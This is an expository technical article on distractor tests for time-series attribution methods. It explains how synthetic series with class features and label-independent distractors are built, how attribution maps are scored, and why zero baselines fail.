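# Distractor patterns in tests of time-series explanations

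## How attribution maps work and how a distractor test is built

Time-series classification assigns a label to a sequence of measurements in time order, such as a heartbeat trace or a machine's vibrations. Neural networks do this well, but a trained network returns only a probability for each label and doesn't show which part of the series led to it. An attribution method partly explains the output by scoring how important each time step of the input was to it. The scores for one input form an attribution map, or saliency map, which software usually draws as colors over the curve.

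Distractor tests check whether such maps highlight the right time steps. The designer generates artificial series in which one inserted pattern, the class feature, determines the label. Another pattern, the distractor, appears at random in every class, independently of the label. The designer trains a classifier on these series, computes its attribution maps, and measures how much of the attribution score falls on the distractor.

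### Why real series are not enough

A widely used real example is GunPoint, which the review *Deep learning for time series classification* (2018) describes. Two actors perform one of two actions. For the label Gun-Draw, the actor takes a replica gun from a hip holster, points it at a target for a second and puts it back. For the label Point, the actor makes the same motions without the gun, pointing a finger instead. Each series tracks the position of the right hand along one axis.

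The two kinds of curve are alike for most of their length, including the plateau in the middle. *Interpretable Time Series Classification using Linear Models and Multi-resolution Multi-domain Symbolic Representations* (2020) reports that they differ at the two ends, with a small bump early on, when the actor draws the gun, and a small dip late in the series, when a hand with no gun to put away moves past the holster. Ideally, a map would color the ends and leave the plateau blank. The review found that maps for two networks, each with almost 100% accuracy, roughly did this.

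The review's other example, the Meat dataset, is harder to interpret. It holds infrared spectra of chicken, pork and turkey, which a classifier can treat like time series. A residual network reached 97% accuracy on it and a plainer convolutional network 83%. The weaker network's map highlighted a bump that pork and turkey both have, and the stronger network's map did not. The review takes this as a sign that the weaker network failed to filter out an uninformative region. That may be right, but a bump shared by pork and turkey could still help to tell both from chicken. The map could also misrepresent what the network used, and there is no ground truth to check it against.

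*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) argues that a correct attribution map is ill-defined for real images, because a model may have learned shortcuts that no human would think of. The paper therefore uses synthetic images, made by pasting simple geometric shapes onto crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The backgrounds do not predict the shape, so the paper counts any attribution score on them as an error, assuming that the model ignores them. Distractor tests apply the same idea to time series.

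### How the main families compute scores

Most of the methods under test are post-hoc, meaning that they work on a trained classifier without changing it. Theissler, Spinnato and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable AI for Time Series Classification*, define an attribution map as one relevance score for every value in the input. A series with 100 steps and four channels (parallel measurements, say from four sensors) therefore gets 400 scores. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) draws the broadest split between methods that calculate gradients and methods that modify the input and observe how the prediction changes.

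The gradient score for step i is the partial derivative ∂F/∂x_i, where F(x) is the classifier's output for the class in question and x_i is the value at step i. It measures how fast the output changes when x_i changes slightly, and computing it takes one backward pass through the network. This local sensitivity is not quite the same as the step's contribution to the output. For example, even a decisive pattern can have a gradient close to zero if the output has already leveled off near its maximum.

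**Input times gradient** multiplies the gradient at each step by the step's value, giving x_i · ∂F/∂x_i. For a linear classifier without a constant term, the output is a weighted sum of the steps, and the scores add up exactly to that output. If two steps have the same gradient but values of 3 and 0.5, the first gets six times the score, so a tall distractor amplifies any small gradient that training has left on it.

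With **integrated gradients**, the user picks a baseline series b, often a flat line, and moves from b to x along a straight path. The score of step i is (x_i − b_i) times the average gradient of F with respect to that step along the path. The average includes gradients from before the output leveled off, and the scores sum to F(x) − F(b). The scores depend on the baseline, and a flat line is not always neutral.

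**Shapley-based methods** use a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Here the players are parts of the series and the payoff is the classifier's output, F. The Shapley value of a part is the change in output when that part is added, averaged over every order in which the parts could be added. *ShapeX* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applies the rule to whole segments. With N segments, the value of one segment is the sum of F(G with the segment) − F(G) over every group G of the other segments, with each difference weighted by |G|! (N − |G| − 1)! / N!.

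In an invented example with two segments, a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.50 with neither the class feature nor the distractor present, 0.90 with the feature alone, 0.60 with the distractor alone and 0.94 with both. The feature adds 0.40 if it comes first and 0.34 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 0.37. The distractor adds 0.10 or 0.04, so its value is 0.07. The two values add up to the whole rise of 0.44. The distractor gets about 16% of the credit, and the classifier does react to it in this example.

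In practice, methods must replace a segment rather than delete it, because the network expects an input of full length. Huang and colleagues use a straight line between the segment's two ends, because zeros or averages can leave abrupt jumps at the edges. Theissler and colleagues raise a different concern about SHAP, the best-known Shapley-based method, and its relatives. These methods assume that the parts vary independently, but neighboring steps of a time series do not.

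**Occlusion and learned masks.** Occlusion overwrites one step or window at a time and records how far the output falls. It is easy to understand, but it can miss redundant patterns. If either of two patterns is enough for the label, removing one changes nothing, so that pattern looks useless. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in a criticism of evaluations that remove features. Learned masks avoid testing one window at a time. *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (2021) introduced Dynamask, which optimizes a separate mask for each input to find a small set of steps that is enough to preserve the prediction.

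**Class activation maps.** Wang, Yan and Oates (2016), in *Time Series Classification from Scratch with Deep Neural Networks*, brought these from images to time series. They need a convolutional network of a particular form. Its last convolutional layer has a number of filters, and filter k produces an activation S_k(t) at each time t. The network pools each filter's activations over time, multiplies the result by a learned weight w_k for the class, and adds up the filters. Since the order of addition makes no difference, one can just as well add up the filters first and keep the times apart:

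M(t) = Σ_k w_k · S_k(t)

M(t) is the map. Grad-CAM, a later variant, replaces the learned weights with averaged gradients.

The activations have limited resolution, though. Wang and colleagues stack filters 8, 5 and 3 steps long, so each value of S_k(t) depends on 14 input steps. A distractor a few steps from the class feature can receive some of the feature's score just because it is close.

### Building the test

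In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) start with an additive model of each series, x = n + f, where n is background noise over the whole length and f contains the class feature inside a window and zeros everywhere else.

*xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) provides this procedure as a Python package, so researchers don't have to program it again for each study. The paper's example defines two classes of 100-step series with the same kind of noise. Class 0 contains a single smooth pulse and class 1 an oscillation, both of height 3. Each pattern fills 30% of the series at a random position. The package generates 200 series for training and 50 for testing from different random seeds. For every series, it also saves a ground-truth mask, a row of zeros and ones that records which steps contain the class feature. The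 mask always matches the feature's position and requires no human annotation.

A distractor test adds a third term:

x = n + f + d

where d is the distractor. One way to generate a series goes as follows.

1. Draw the label y.
2. Draw the distractor without looking at y: whether it occurs, its shape, its height and its position. In symbols, P(d | y) = P(d).
3. Put the class feature for y at a random position in the remaining space.
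4. Add the background noise.
5. Save one mask for the feature and another for the distractor.

The order of steps 2 and 3 matters when the class features differ in length. Patterns should not overlap, and *CENDRe* (2026), which also builds synthetic series with masks, injects them at random, non-overlapping positions. If the designer places the feature first and fits the distractor into the remaining space, the distractor's position depends slightly on the label. Drawing the distractor first avoids this.

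The xaitimesynth package has no dedicated distractor component, but any generator can serve as background or feature, and users can supply their own functions. A user can therefore create a distractor by adding a randomly placed pulse to the background. The automatic mask correctly covers only the class feature, so the user has to record the distractor's window separately. *AnchorMoE* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2026) follows the same convention in its own data. Its masks mark the patterns that define the class and leave out strong patterns that don't depend on the label.

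Independence from the label is what makes score on d suspicious. Seen alone, the distractor says nothing about the class, so a classifier has no reason to consult it unless it needs d to cancel noise in some other input, as with what statisticians call a suppressor variable. (In *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients* (2020), "distractor" has this narrower sense of something that a model must cancel.)

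A distractor test needs random positions for both the class feature and the distractor. If the class feature always sits in the same place, a classifier can learn the position without learning the shape. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification* (2023), a linear Ridge model classified every series correctly on three commonly used synthetic datasets with a fixed informative block. The paper recommends against using such benchmarks, at least with those settings. Fixed positions also make attribution maps look more accurate than they are. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) notes that a naive baseline that always points to the center of a photograph does well on one popular localization test. The distractor's position has to vary too, since otherwise the network could learn to skip certain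 time steps without learning to ignore a pattern.

When the training series of every class contain distractors, relying on them lowers accuracy, so the classifier may learn to ignore them. Adding distractors only at test time would be simpler, but the classifier would have had no chance to learn that they are irrelevant. It may well react to them, and a map that highlights them could then be accurate. Arras and colleagues raise a similar objection to evaluations that blot out pixels, which can push images outside the training distribution. Their own benchmark uses unmodified images from that distribution.

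A distractor test needs a classifier with high accuracy on test data, because a classifier that has not learned the task gives the attribution method nothing correct to find. How well a method finds the relevant inputs thus depends on the model and its performance, which the Dynamask paper lists among the main difficulties of evaluation. Studies therefore usually set an accuracy threshold. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020) reports results only for models above 95% accuracy, and even then many combinations of network and method failed to pick out the informative features. The networks of Baer and colleagues exceeded 0.9 in both accuracy and F1 score, a related measure, on every dataset except one, where one network had an F1 of 0.7. Xie and colleagues also discard every test series that the classifier gets wrong.

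Zhou and colleagues state the argument behind the thresholds precisely. If no classifier can do better than p\* without using the feature, then a model whose expected accuracy exceeds p\* must be using it. A model that doesn't use the feature could still score above p\* on a particular test set by luck, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of this. In a balanced two-class task, p\* is one half, and the probability of guessing at least 45 of 50 test series correctly is about two in a billion.

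This reasoning has two gaps. First, accuracy counts correct labels and ignores probabilities, so the invented classifier above is scored as right both times, even though its probability rises from 0.90 to 0.94 when the distractor appears. Second, high accuracy shows that the model uses the feature, but not that it uses only that feature.

The other gap is that p\* may be higher than the designer thinks. Baer warns that the generator can leave unintended differences between classes, which a model may exploit in place of the feature. The package's example could contain one. A pulse has a positive average, while an oscillation over whole periods averages zero. The example also specifies standardization. If the software subtracts each series' own mean, the background noise ends up slightly lower in class 0 than in class 1, and steps outside the mask carry some information about the label. A network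 may not use so faint a signal when an obvious one is available, but comparing the background levels of the two classes would reveal the difference.

If only class 1 has a feature, a model can recognize class 0 by the feature's absence, and then no particular time step in a class 0 series is the right one to highlight. Zhou and colleagues therefore accept attribution scores anywhere that a feature of either class might have appeared. *CENDRe* gives absences their own masks. The xaitimesynth example avoids the problem by giving each class a pattern.

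### Two meanings of "indistinguishable"

Descriptions of these tests sometimes call distractors indistinguishable, which can mean two quite different things.

A distractor must have the same distribution in every class, so that someone who saw only the distractors could not tell which class they came from. A pattern that occurs in 70% of the series in one class and 30% in the other is a confounder, and a good classifier will use it. *CENDRe* includes a set of series with such confounders, in which the confounder ratio varies between datasets.

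A distractor can also look like the class feature, with the same shape, height and length, but it doesn't have to. For example, a square wave can be a distractor in a task about pulses, even though the two are easy to tell apart. A look-alike makes the test harder because the method can't use appearance to distinguish it from the class feature. The two must still differ in some other way, such as their channel, position or surroundings, or the classifier could not solve the task. CLEVR-XAI, the image benchmark of Arras and colleagues, uses look-alikes. Each picture contains 3 to 10 objects and comes with a question, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. The picture may contain other spheres, but only the tiny cyan one is relevant to the question.

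A pattern's appearance can affect how well a method scores. Huang and colleagues object that in several popular synthetic datasets, the class feature is much taller than the rest of the series, so a method can do well by flagging extreme values. They built pairs of datasets, one with inserted patterns no taller than the baseline wave and one with taller patterns. In the pair where the number of patterns determines the label, with a transformer as the classifier, the method TimeX++ scored 0.37 on the version with shorter patterns and 0.64 on the version with taller ones. These scores are AUPRC, a measure explained below, where 1 is perfect. They conclude that TimeX++ and its predecessor TimeX tend to mistake outliers for key features.

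The paper's appendix suggests that this conclusion is too general. With a convolutional network as the classifier, the order reverses, and TimeX++ scores 0.32 on the equal-height version and 0.20 on the tall one. Height can affect the result, but the direction depends on the classifier. Matching heights in a distractor test, or at least varying them on purpose, helps keep a method's bias toward tall patterns from being mistaken for an ability to identify the patterns that matter for the task.

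### Scoring a map

For example, a series might have 100 steps, with the class feature occupying 10, a distractor another 10 and background the remaining 80. Map 1 gives each feature step a score of 0.05, each distractor step 0.03 and each background step 0.0025, so the scores add up to 1. Map 2 is the same, but with the feature and distractor scores swapped.

**AUPRC**, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well the map ranks feature steps above other steps. The curve plots precision against recall as a threshold drops from above the highest score and selects more steps. Precision is the fraction of selected steps that lie in the mask, and recall is the fraction of the mask's steps that are selected. Map 1 scores all ten feature steps above every other step, so its AUPRC is 1.0. A random map scores about as much as the fraction of all steps that lie in the mask, here 0.10.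 Baer and colleagues therefore also use a normalized version, (AUPRC − fraction) / (1 − fraction), which is about 0 for a random map and 1 for a perfect one.

In Map 2 the ten distractor steps come first. The first feature step is the eleventh on the list, with a precision of 1/11. The second brings precision to 2/12, and so on up to 10/20. The average of these ten numbers is 0.33. (This assumes tiny differences between the feature scores, as a real map would have. With exact ties the answer depends on the software: 0.25 if it joins the points of the curve with straight lines, 0.5 if it uses steps.)

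**Precision at K** is the fraction of the K highest-scoring steps that lie inside the mask, where K is the size of the mask. Arras and colleagues call this relevance rank accuracy. Map 1 scores 1 and Map 2 scores 0. Xie and colleagues report it together with IoU at K, the overlap between the selected steps and the mask divided by their union. For a single series with K steps selected and K steps in the mask, IoU at K equals p / (2 − p), where p is the precision, so it is not independent evidence.

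**Relevance mass accuracy**, also from Arras and colleagues, uses the scores instead of their ranks. It is the fraction of the map's total score that falls inside the mask, which is 50% for Map 1 and 30% for Map 2.

**Distractor share** is the same calculation for the distractor's mask. It uses a formula that Zhou and colleagues call Attr%, which is the sum of absolute scores on a chosen set of features divided by the sum over the whole input. They expect Attr% to fall toward 0 as the model's performance improves if the chosen features carry no information about the label. Map 1 has a distractor share of 30% and Map 2 has one of 50%.

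Two more maps help show what each number can miss. Map 3 puts 0.05 on each feature step, like Map 1, but spreads the other half of the total evenly over the remaining 90 steps. Map 4 comes from a crude pattern detector that gives 0.04 to each of the 20 steps with an inserted pattern and 0.0025 to each background step.

| Map | AUPRC | Precision at 10 | Relevance mass accuracy | Distractor share |
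|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: feature above distractor | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% | 30% |
| 2: distractor above feature | about 0.33 | 0 | 30% | 50% |
| 3: feature, then an even spread | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% | 5.6% |
| 4: any inserted pattern | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | 40% | 40% |
| Random | about 0.10 | about 0.10 | about 10% | about 10% |

Maps 1 and 3 agree on every measure except the last. But a user would see two colored regions in Map 1, one of them meaningless, with each distractor step at twelve times the background level. AUPRC does not reflect this because it depends only on the order of the scores, and Map 1 ranks every relevant step above all the others. Relevance mass accuracy shows that half of the score is in the wrong place, but not whether that half forms a false second peak or is spread thinly over the rest of the series.

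Map 2 is worse in a more obvious way, since its ten highest-ranked steps are all wrong. Its AUPRC is still more than three times that of a random map because it ranks the 80 background steps at the bottom, which takes no knowledge of the task. Map 4, a detector that cannot tell the class feature from the distractor, reaches about 0.5. A method can therefore score above chance and still credit distractors. In this example, a score of 0.4 would be four times chance but lower than Map 4's. So to support claims about distractors, a study has to report the distractor share separately, alongside its localization score.

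The distractor share also depends on how negative scores are handled. Many methods give negative scores to steps that count against the predicted class. If the distractor steps in Map 1 had scores of −0.03, the formula with absolute values would still give 30%, while setting negative scores to zero first would give a distractor share of 0 and raise relevance mass accuracy to 71%. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of turning raw scores into a positive map and reported the best one for each method and measure, so this choice can affect how methods compare. The report should also state the number of distractor steps, because a 30% share is three times what an even spread would give if one distractor covers a tenth of the series, but exactly an even spread if there are three distractors of that length.

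## A constant background shared by every class

The simplest distractor is a background that appears in every class alongside the class feature. It carries no information about the label, so an attribution map should assign it no importance. Two early studies, from 2020 and 2021, tested attribution methods on roughly this kind of data. Researchers have since built harder tests, but the 2021 study found a problem with values near zero that still affects widely used methods.

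### A block in a noisy grid

*Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) uses data that combine a noisy background with class evidence, with no separate distractor. Each series is a grid of 50 channels by 50 time steps. The researchers add 1 to every cell in one block of the grid for the positive class and subtract 1 for the negative class. The paper's *Supplementary Material* describes ten layouts, in which the block is fixed or moves and covers from under 5% to over 35% of the grid. In two layouts, the class depends on the block's position instead of its value. Each layout is combined with seven kinds of background, ranging from pure Gaussian noise to sine waves with added noise, for a total of 70 datasets.

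The benchmark tests ten attribution methods on four networks: an LSTM, which reads a series step by step and carries a memory forward; an LSTM with added attention to earlier inputs; a temporal convolutional network (TCN); and a transformer. The methods include gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion and an approximation of Shapley values, with a random ranking as a control.

In the failures mentioned earlier, on networks with over 95% accuracy, the maps often found the right time steps but highlighted almost every channel at those steps, including channels without any class evidence. The choice of network mattered more than the choice of method. On the LSTM, masking the cells that a method ranked highest reduced accuracy about as much as masking random cells. Maps became much clearer when the researchers treated the grid as an image and used an ordinary convolutional network, or when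 they unrolled a series into one long channel for the TCN. They concluded that the methods fail when time and channels are both present, but left the mathematical reason as an open question.

Accuracy above 95% is weaker evidence here than it sounds. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, the sign of a single cell in the block gives the right class 84% of the time, and the average of three cells gives it 96% of the time. A network could therefore pass the threshold using only three of the block's more than 875 cells. The paper acknowledges that a model might not need every informative cell, so a map that leaves most of the block blank may be accurate, but scores on channels without class evidence are harder to justify.

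Since the maps were better at finding times than channels, the paper proposes temporal saliency rescaling (TSR), which scores the two separately on top of any existing method:

1. Set all channels at one time step to zero, recompute the map, and add up the absolute changes across the whole map. This sum is the step's time score.
2. For each step whose time score exceeds a threshold α, set one channel at a time to zero and add up the changes in the same way. This gives a channel score.
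3. Multiply the two scores.

With plain gradients on a TCN, TSR moderately raised the area under the precision-recall curve, from 0.331 to 0.399 for a block in the middle and from 0.225 to 0.335 for a moving block. (The paper weights precision and recall by the scores, so these figures don't compare directly with ordinary AUPRC.) The gain requires more computation. Ismail and colleagues estimate that TSR needs about T + T(1 − α)N maps for T steps and N channels, where α here is the fraction of steps that the second stage skips. A 50 by 50 grid needs 2,550 maps with no skipping, or 300 if the second stage skips 90% of the steps. TSR did not improve SmoothGrad or Gradient SHAP, two methods that add random noise to the input.

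The meta-reviewer at NeurIPS, which published the paper, liked the idea of using the synthetic data as a "unit test" but saw merit in doubts about whether the results carry over to real data. Later evidence on TSR is mixed. *WinTSR* (Islam and Fox, 2024) compared eleven methods on real data, and TSR came fourth on electricity and third on traffic. Simple ablation, which occludes one value at a time, ranked above it on both. The paper's own variant of TSR, which needs less computation, came first. These rankings come from masking tests, though, because the real data have no ground truth.

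TSR masks with zeros, which is sensible for Gaussian noise because zero is the noise's average and lies halfway between the two classes. This mask would fail if the class evidence were a stretch of zeros, because masking would then change nothing.

### Square waves on a level background

Frick, Glüge and colleagues (2021) built such a case in *Explainable Deep Learning for Medical Time Series Data*. They define the true explanation as all the time steps that provide distinctive information for the class in question, and they leave out any feature that could also appear in other classes. In their heartbeat example, a small bump called the P wave comes before the tall spike in a normal rhythm but is missing in atrial fibrillation. They mark the P wave for the normal class and the steps where it could have been for atrial fibrillation. They leave the spike unmarked, even though it is much taller,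 because both classes have it.

They then generated four datasets with 1,000 series per class. In the simplest, class 1 has a negative square wave and class 2 a positive one, both with added white noise. Another adds a constant background, and a wide version repeats the pattern so that each series has two relevant regions. The inverted version has no noise, and its signal drops from the background level to zero in the relevant region.

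The paper's fidelity score is essentially relevance mass accuracy. Its false negative rate is the fraction of true steps that receive no more than 1/N of the map's total relevance, where N is the length of the series. A map can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In one of the paper's heartbeat examples, a map with a narrow peak inside the marked region has a perfect fidelity of 1.0 but a false negative rate of 0.8.

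Frick and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to perfect test accuracy and compared seven methods on the three noisy datasets. Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, did best on both scores, just ahead of Grad-CAM. Occlusion came next, slightly ahead of input times gradient, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer. The plain gradient was clearly the worst.

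The test's design may explain some of this ranking. Grad-CAM maps are smooth and coarse, which suits a wide square wave with nothing nearby. The fidelity formula, as printed, divides by the sum of the signed scores, which can be close to zero for a gradient with both positive and negative values. The mask covers the whole square wave, although a network might need only its edges. In their own datasets with constant level shifts, Baer and colleagues found that maps overlapped poorly with the mask, which they think is probably because the maps highlighted the points of change.

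The methods failed on the inverted data. Frick and colleagues had expected this of the three that multiply by the input, but Grad-CAM's failure surprised them. Occlusion also failed, because it replaced zeros with zeros.

### Why a decisive zero gets no credit

A linear classifier on series of four time steps is enough to reproduce the problem. The background is 1. In class A the signal drops to 0 at step 2, and in class B it drops to 0 at step 3, so the two series are (1, 0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0, 1). The classifier F(x) = x₃ − x₂ gives +1 for class A and −1 for class B.

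For the class A series, the gradient is (0, −1, 1, 0), and multiplying it by the input gives (0, 0, 1, 0). The drop at step 2 gets −1 × 0 = 0, and step 3, where the background is intact, gets all the credit. Occlusion with zeros gives the same result, because overwriting step 2 changes nothing, while overwriting step 3 lowers the output from 1 to 0. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that input times gradient, integrated gradients, LRP and one-step occlusion all agree on a linear model with a zero baseline, so switching between them would not help here.

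Integrated gradients do let the user change the baseline. On a linear model the score of a step is its weight times its distance from the baseline, so the map for the same series and the same classifier can come out quite differently:

| Flat baseline | Score of the drop (step 2) | Score of the background (step 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75, the average of the series | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1, the background level | 1 | 0 |

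The scores in every row add up to 1, as the method guarantees. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) recommends checking that the classifier's output for the baseline is near zero, but here F is exactly zero for any flat series, so all three baselines pass. The paper also recommends that the baseline convey a complete absence of signal, which is more useful. In this example, that means an undisturbed background, a flat line at 1.

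The map with the zero baseline isn't false either. An intact background at step 3 rules out class B, and it is what raises the output compared with a flat line at zero. The inverted dataset may have the same structure, since two stretches at zero can't differ in sign and the classes must differ in some other way, such as position. If so, the rule that Frick and colleagues apply to the missing P wave would arguably put both places in the mask, and part of the collapse would result from how the mask is defined.

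They attribute Grad-CAM's behavior to a multiplication deeper in the network. If every input that a filter covers is zero, its activation is zero, and so is everything that later layers compute from that activation. The Grad-CAM map is a weighted sum of activations, so it is zero there too. This is strictly true only for filters without a bias term, and they did not test the explanation separately.

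One can also shift the data and leave the baseline at zero. Subtracting 1 from every step turns the class A series into (0, −1, 0, 0). F still returns 1 and its gradient is the same, but input times gradient is now (0, 1, 0, 0), which gives all the credit to the drop. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, show that this works for neural networks in general. If one adds a constant m to the input x, changing the first layer's bias from b to b − wᵀm cancels the shift exactly, so outputs and gradients stay the same. But input times gradient changes, and so do integrated gradients with a zero baseline. By choosing m, they made a drawing of a cat appear in the explanation of a handwritten digit.

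Ancona and colleagues illustrate the case for multiplying the gradient by the input with a model of future capital, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where $100,000 is in the first investment and $1,000 in the second. The gradient is larger for the second, which is the right guide for someone deciding where to put the next dollar. But the first contributed $105,000 of the final $115,000, and only the multiplication shows this. The argument works because zero means that nothing was invested, whereas zero on a sensor's scale may be just another reading.

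The multiplication is not the only reason that maps find large features more easily. In all four datasets where Baer and colleagues varied only the height of the feature, maps located the taller feature better on average. Plain gradients, which involve no multiplication, showed the same tendency on both of the study's networks. For level shifts, however, integrated gradients did slightly better on the lower shift.

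### When zero is the symptom

*TIMING* (2025), which adapts integrated gradients to time series, reports that zero is still the usual baseline for such data. This can be a problem in esophageal manometry, which measures pressure along the gullet during swallowing, because disease can show up as missing pressure. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* that a zero baseline then matches the diseased region, so the factor (x − b) vanishes where it should be largest. They used a generative model to produce a healthy version of each recording and took that as the baseline.

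On the manometry data, this reduced the share of the score outside the region marked as diseased from 85% to 72%. A baseline of all ones, the opposite extreme from zeros, gave 88%. So moving the baseline away from the diseased values was not enough, and the new baseline's resemblance to the rest of the recording seems to have mattered. 72% is still a lot, although the classifier may legitimately use information outside the marked region.

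A background that varies over time can also be out of phase with the recording. Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026), in *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, use the patient's resting heartbeat as the baseline, since no heart normally produces a flat line at zero. If the resting beat starts at a different phase from the recording, subtracting it creates differences unrelated to the patient's condition. They therefore slide the baseline through one cardiac cycle and keep the shift that best matches the recording.

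### What a constant background leaves untested

A constant background is much easier to deal with than a distractor. It is identical in every series, so a network can cancel it with a bias term, as in the construction by Kindermans and colleagues, and doesn't have to learn to ignore a pattern that comes and goes. It also looks nothing like a square wave, so on the inverted data, a crude procedure that marks every departure from the usual level would get a perfect fidelity score without using the classifier. The wide dataset contains a second square wave, but it also depends on the class, so marking both is correct. The test would penalize this procedure only if one of the two waves appeared at random in both classes, because the procedure would still mark both.

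## Square waves in a task decided by sine-wave frequencies

Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, built a dataset whose distractors appear intermittently and somewhat resemble the class feature. Two of the six channels in each series contain a short burst of sine wave, and the sum of the two sine frequencies determines the label. Some of the other four channels contain a square wave, whose frequency comes from the same range but has no effect on the label. Later work calls the dataset FreqSum.

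The dataset is partly a response to two faults that Turbé and colleagues see in the shifted-block benchmark of Ismail and colleagues. First, adding a constant to a block shifts the average of the series, so a network can classify the series without learning how the signal changes over time, which is usually what matters in real tasks. Second, scoring a map against the block assumes that the network uses all of the evidence inside the block and nothing outside it.

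FreqSum corrects the first fault, since no single time step reveals a frequency. The second fault applies to any dataset with a mask, including FreqSum. A 50 Hz burst contains ten cycles, and a network may need only a few of them to estimate the frequency. Turbé and colleagues measured how far the classifier's output falls when noise replaces the time steps that a map ranks highest. They did not score maps against the known locations of class features, although Baer lists the study among those that have such locations.

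### How the generator builds a series

A series has 500 steps of 2 milliseconds each, so it lasts one second. The generator works as follows.

1. Give every channel a slow sine wave of 2 to 5 Hz, at half height.
2. Pick two channels at random and add a sine burst to each, 100 steps long and at a random time. Draw the two frequencies, f₁ and f₂, from the whole numbers between 10 and 50.
3. Add a square wave to each of the other four channels with probability 0.5, again with a frequency between 10 and 50.
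4. Set the label to 1 if f₁ + f₂ is at least 60, and to 0 otherwise.

Suppose the generator puts a 22 Hz sine burst in channel 2 and a 31 Hz sine burst in channel 5. Each lasts a fifth of a second, so they complete 4.4 and 6.2 cycles. Channels 1 and 4 get square waves of 45 and 18 Hz, and channels 3 and 6 have only the slow wave. The label is 0 because the sine frequencies sum to 22 + 31 = 53. Raising the second burst to 40 Hz would bring the sum to 62 and change the label, but changing or deleting the square waves would not affect it. A network that used the 45 Hz square wave in place of one of the sine bursts would get a sum of 67 or 76 and predict the wrong class.

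### Why a network must recognize what it ignores

A network can't solve this task by ignoring certain channels, because the sine bursts can appear in any of them. A series has two square waves on average, and only one series in 16 has none. A classifier might measure every frequency perfectly but be unable to tell a sine from a square wave. Its best strategy would then be to check every pair of waves and choose the class that most pairs support. It would be right about five times out of six with one square wave present, three times out of four with two, and about 78% of the time over the whole dataset.

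Turbé and colleagues report test accuracies of 94.2% for a Bi-LSTM (an LSTM that reads the series in both directions), 95.8% for a convolutional network (CNN) and 92.9% for a transformer. By the argument of Zhou and colleagues, all three must therefore distinguish sine waves from square waves. The remaining errors may have little to do with square waves. About 14% of series have a sum between 57 and 62, and a network that guessed on all of those would lose 7 points of accuracy. The transformer's precision was 0.978 and its recall 0.875, so if class 1 is the positive class, it mostly missed sums that did reach 60. This also suggests that square waves weren't the cause, since adding them in would make the sum too high.

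A 20 Hz square wave is a sum of sine waves: one at 20 Hz, one at 60 Hz that is a third as strong, and weaker ones at higher odd multiples of 20 Hz. A filter tuned to 20 Hz therefore responds to the square wave too, 1.27 times as strongly as to a sine wave of the same height. One way to tell the two shapes apart is to subtract three times the response at 60 Hz from the response at 20 Hz. This gives 1 − 0 = 1 for a sine wave of height 1, and 1.27 − 3 × 0.42, which is zero apart from rounding, for a square wave of the same height.

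The output of this invented filter doesn't depend on the square wave, but a map can still highlight it. Because the filter is linear, input times gradient gives the exact contribution of every time step. For the square wave, the contributions are positive in the middle of each half-cycle and negative near the jumps. The positive contributions sum to 3.08 per half-cycle (in arbitrary units), compared with 2.97 for the sine. Including the negative ones lowers the square wave's total to zero and the sine's to 1.57. Software that shows only positive scores would therefore color the two about equally. Real networks may separate the shapes differently, but they all have to process the square wave to reject it, and both of the main evaluations on FreqSum use only positive scores.

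### Scoring maps by loss of output

Replacing important steps with noise should lower the classifier's output, but any input unlike the training data might also lower it. An older remedy, ROAR (remove and retrain), removes the same steps from the training data and retrains the network. Turbé and colleagues object that the retrained network may rely on different steps, so the result is weak evidence about the original network.

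They instead corrupt the series during the original training. For each batch, they pick a fraction between 0 and 80% and overwrite that share of the series with draws from a normal distribution, in blocks of one to seven steps. They chose the upper limit because attribution methods rarely gave positive scores to more than 80% of a series. The network thus learns to classify series damaged by the same kind of noise used at test time. The match is imperfect because training noise lands at random and usually leaves part of each burst intact, whereas a good map directs the noise at exactly those bursts.

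The score for one corrupted series is the relative fall in output:

S̃ = (S(X) − S(X̄)) / S(X)

Here S(X) is the network's probability for the class on the original series, and S(X̄) is its probability for the same class on the corrupted series. A fall from 0.96 to 0.24 gives S̃ = 0.75. The procedure overwrites the top 5% of the positively scored values, then the top 15%, and so on up to all of them. It plots S̃ against the fraction of the whole series overwritten and takes the area under the curve. A map scores close to 1 if overwriting a few values removes nearly all of the class probability.

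Turbé and colleagues tested six methods. Shapley sampling estimates Shapley values from a random sample of orders, and KernelShap estimates them with a regression on random combinations of inputs. DeepLift compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a baseline and passes the difference back to the input, and DeepLiftShap averages this over many baselines. Integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP complete the list. The areas for the synthetic data were:

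| Method | Bi-LSTM | CNN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley sampling | 0.554 | 0.757 | 0.943 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.392 | 0.673 | 0.943 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.480 | 0.659 | 0.929 |
| DeepLiftShap | 0.439 | 0.717 | 0.800 |
| DeepLift | 0.381 | 0.626 | 0.652 |
| KernelShap | 0.291 | 0.335 | 0.362 |
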